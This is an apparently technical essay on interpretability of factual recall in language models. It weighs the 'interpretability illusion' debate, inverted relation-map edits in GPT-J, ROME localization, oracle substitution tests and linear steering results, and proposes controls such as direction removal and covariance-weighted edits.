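In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Real inputs make a network's activations vary along many directions, including some that later layers don't use, so a direction that represents something genuine may well have a part that those layers don't use.

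In their main example, they apply Makelov and colleagues' check to h₃, the unit that the toy network uses. The check removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the output under the output weights (0, 2, 1). This turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along the remaining vector has only 20 per cent of the original effect. In our example, the score would rise from −1 to only −0.6, so the genuine direction fails the check.

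The 20 per cent figure holds only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the full effect returns and h₃ passes the check. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because removing its inert part leaves the same direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

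It can do so if h₁ and h₂ belong to an MLP and h₃ is a separate route around it, which is closer to how GPT-2 works. Removing the inert part of the diagonal then leaves only h₂, which is zero for every musician. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would make the diagonal the genuine direction. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

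The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, patching the hidden state changed about 70 per cent of answers and patching the MLP changed 4 per cent, close to the original 74.8 and 4.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues consider a consistent shift in the log-odds important even if the answer rarely changes.

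Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model output "Rome", and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. Inverted-map edits meet this standard, because the eight subjects used to estimate W are not the ones edited.

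### The toy network with an inverted map

An inverted-map edit does not copy a component from one state to another, so it does not need an inert direction to determine the size of the change. However, it may still use a dormant direction, as calculating the edit for the toy network shows.

The derivative of the score with respect to the three units is (0, 2, 1). As a relation map, it is perfectly faithful because the network is already linear. Changing Davis's score from −1 to 1 requires an increase of 2, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest step that achieves it:

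Δs = 2 × (0, 2, 1)/5 = (0, 0.8, 0.4)

Davis's units become (−1, 0.8, −0.6), and the score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The edit succeeds, and so does inserting Stevens's whole state, so both premises of Hernandez and colleagues' argument are true. The map also describes the network's computation exactly. Yet 80 per cent of the edit's effect passes through the second unit, which is zero for every musician, and the edited state is very different from Stevens's, which is (1, 0, 1).

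The pseudo-inverse favours directions to which the output is sensitive, whether or not real subjects differ along them. The low-rank version does the same in GPT-J, since it keeps the largest singular values of W. An edit in GPT-J could therefore succeed partly by pushing the subject state to values it never has in ordinary text. The toy network shows that high edit success, a faithful map and a successful oracle would not rule this out, but it doesn't show that this happens in GPT-J.

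The oracle does help rule out a more extreme possibility, that h₃ bypasses the subject state because later tokens have already copied the instrument from a lower layer. The state would then contain only h₁ and h₂, and the map would become (0, 2), which gives the same answer for every musician. An edit through h₂ could still produce "guitar", but inserting Stevens's real values for h₁ and h₂ could not. In Hernandez and colleagues' plots, the edit and the oracle succeed and fail at similar layers, which is good evidence that the edits do not depend entirely on a component like h₂.

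### Successful edits where the fact is not stored

A related problem affects ROME. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for a fact, and their successful edits in those layers seemed to confirm the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* cites many studies that use edits in this way. It argues that a successful edit does not show that the edited component is necessary, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localization evidence is stronger. It found that localization is a poor guide to editing success, because rank-one edits can also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

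Makelov and colleagues suggest a mechanism for this result. They approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening along one direction of the MLP activations, which worked well in many middle layers. They measured success as the increase in the new object's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. When they removed the inert part of the direction, this score fell below 0.001 in every case. A rank-one edit can create a new route through an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact, so a successful edit in a layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

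Relation maps do better on proportionality, since edits generally succeed more often for relations with more faithful maps. But tuning strengthened this correlation, which is across relations rather than layers. The best layer for an edit is also not necessarily the layer where the model stores an attribute or begins to extract it. For example, edits to a city's country worked best in a layer where the map could not yet reliably predict the country.

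### Why edits to chief executives fail

Failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-J names many chief executives correctly, but the relation map rarely predicts these answers and most edits fail. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model extracts them in a more complicated, non-linear way. They note that the least faithful maps tend to be for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Perhaps there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

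One possible explanation is that the subject state encodes who the chief executive is, but later layers extract the name with a non-linear function that no single matrix approximates well.

Alternatively, the subject state may identify the company without containing the name of its chief executive. Geva and colleagues report that the attention heads that extract an attribute often encode associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Such a head could use those weights to produce the name from the company's identity. How much attention contributes may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs are important for storing facts in GPT-type models, whereas Qwen-type models store them more in attention. An edit that works in GPT-J could therefore fail in a Qwen model even if the relation is equally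 linear in both.

The remaining explanation is leakage through later tokens, which could defeat even a perfect map.

Oracle substitution at the same token and layer as the edit can help to distinguish these explanations.

| Oracle | Inverted-map edit | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The state at this place can determine the answer, so the map or its inverse is at fault |
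| Fails | Fails | The place is at fault: the change comes too late, or other tokens carry the information |
| Fails | Succeeds | The edit exaggerates the attribute or uses a direction along which real subjects do not differ |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither is at fault, although the edit may still differ from a natural change |

When both fail, the researcher can repeat the oracle in earlier layers or at every token of the company's name. If the oracle then succeeds, the original failure was due to where the edit was made.

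A successful oracle does not show whether the readout is non-linear or attention supplies the attribute, because the inserted state also contains the new company's identity. An attention head that supplies names from its own weights would use that identity to produce the chief executive's name. Testing trained probes on companies outside their training data could help. If a probe predicts their chief executives correctly, the subject state probably contains the names in some form. If a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the encoding is probably non-linear. If both fail, the attention explanation becomes more likely, although the probes may just have had too few examples.

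Hernandez and colleagues show the oracle's success only in charts, without listing its score for each relation, so we cannot settle the case of chief executives from the published scores. A low faithfulness score alone does not show that the model's readout is non-linear. Constellations would be another useful case because their map predicts answers more often than it changes them, as we would expect if the attribute were readable but the edit came too late.

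### A theory that predicts readable attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, from May 2026, gives a theoretical reason to expect relation maps. It considers a one-layer transformer that must memorize N subjects, each with an attribute for each of R relations. The paper proves that the subjects' embeddings can store these facts, whereas a standard account treats the MLP as a lookup table for them. Each embedding is a sum of R attribute vectors, and a small MLP selects the attribute for the relation in the prompt. An embedding dimension of 6R log N + 1 is enough, so multiplying the number of subjects by a thousand adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation.

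The researchers trained such networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the embeddings had enough dimensions, a linear map from a subject's embedding to its attribute worked almost perfectly for every relation. They also inverted these maps to change one attribute at a time. These edits changed the answer about that attribute and mostly preserved answers about the subject's other relations. As in GPT-J, the edits worked best with a low-rank inverse.

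Another experiment provides stronger evidence that the network uses this structure. The researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones, used the inverted maps to calculate new subject embeddings, and left the MLP unchanged. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. The maps had therefore captured the MLP's input format accurately enough to construct whole embeddings in that format.

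The researchers also trained networks with fixed random embeddings. These networks also memorized the facts perfectly but needed more dimensions (at least 512 instead of 128 for 16 relations). Linear maps from their subject embeddings predicted the attributes no better than chance. A network can therefore answer every question correctly without storing attributes in a linearly readable form at the subject.

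The network proposed in the theory has one MLP for all relations and no separate matrix for each. When the relation stays the same, the selector passes on the same part of every subject's embedding, so a matrix can describe the result accurately. A relation map W could therefore describe the model's behaviour well for one relation even if no component of the model stores W or multiplies by it.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers trained linear probes on five models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families and tested the probes on subjects outside the training data. On an external benchmark of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which they used for three of the models, the probes' top prediction was correct for 53 to 55 per cent of the facts the models knew, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The attributes are clearly readable,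 but the researchers did not intervene in these models, so this evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge.

### Readable information that steering could not use

Another paper from May 2026, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), shows that information that can be read from a model's hidden states may be of little use for changing its behaviour. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after extended reasoning. A linear classifier on the hidden states distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, a reliable but small improvement on the 66.7 per cent from always guessing the more common kind.

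Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors to the hidden states. None of the 29 settings reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions, although the vectors changed 38 to 56 per cent of answers in the three settings that Liu examined in detail. Steering with the same code did affect whether the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

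Removing the direction for these errors from the hidden state had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. A variant of the removal that adjusted for variation within each group lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. The direction seems to matter for the model's answers, although adding it does not correct them. Liu's explanation is that about 88 per cent of the direction coincides with a general difference between wrong and right answers, so changing the state along it may also disturb computations that the model needs. A small non-linear network trained to adjust the state improved accuracy by 2.8 points.

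This result shows that an attribute can be readable without being easy to change, so the success of inverted-map edits is informative. It does not predict that edits to entity attributes will fail, because correcting a chain of medical reasoning is much harder than changing "trumpet" to "guitar", and the classifier's signal was weak from the start. The result also shows the value of a removal test with random directions for comparison. Hernandez and colleagues do not report such a test for relation maps.

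### Controls that could settle the question

To test whether ordinary answers depend on the relation map's input directions, a researcher could remove the information along them:

s_removed = s − VᵨVᵨᵀ(s − s̄)

The columns of Vᵨ are the ρ input directions with the largest singular values of W, and s̄ is the average subject state for the relation. The formula replaces the components of Miles Davis's state along those directions with those of s̄ and leaves the rest of his state unchanged. If GPT-J uses these directions to recall his instrument, it should stop answering "trumpet" but still give his birthplace correctly. If the edits worked only through dormant directions, this replacement would change almost nothing, because real subjects hardly differ along them.

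The researcher should compare this with removing the same number of directions chosen at random, and the same number from another relation's map. The second comparison is more important. The output is by definition sensitive to W's main directions, so removing them might do more damage than removing random ones even if they had nothing specifically to do with instruments.

The edits need similar controls. A step of the same length in a random direction would show whether any large disturbance can change the answer. It would probably produce "guitar" very rarely, so outperforming it would be only weak evidence that the edit uses the instrument map. A more demanding control would multiply the difference between the outputs for "guitar" and "trumpet" by the inverse of the birthplace map, then rescale the step to the same length. If this produced "guitar" just as often, the edit's success would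 not depend on anything specific to the instrument map, which might only provide a general way to change the output through the subject state. The researcher should try several relations because some relation maps overlap.

Finally, the step itself could take account of how real subjects vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of their states, the smallest step relative to that variation is

Δs = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹(o′ − o)

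ROME weights its keys in a similar way. In the toy network, this formula gives (2, 0, 2), which turns Davis's state into exactly Stevens's and leaves the dormant unit at zero. In GPT-J, the inverse in the formula would again have to be low-rank. If edits in GPT-J worked equally well with this step at the length the formula gives, it would be much harder to attribute their success to overshooting or to directions that the model does not normally use.
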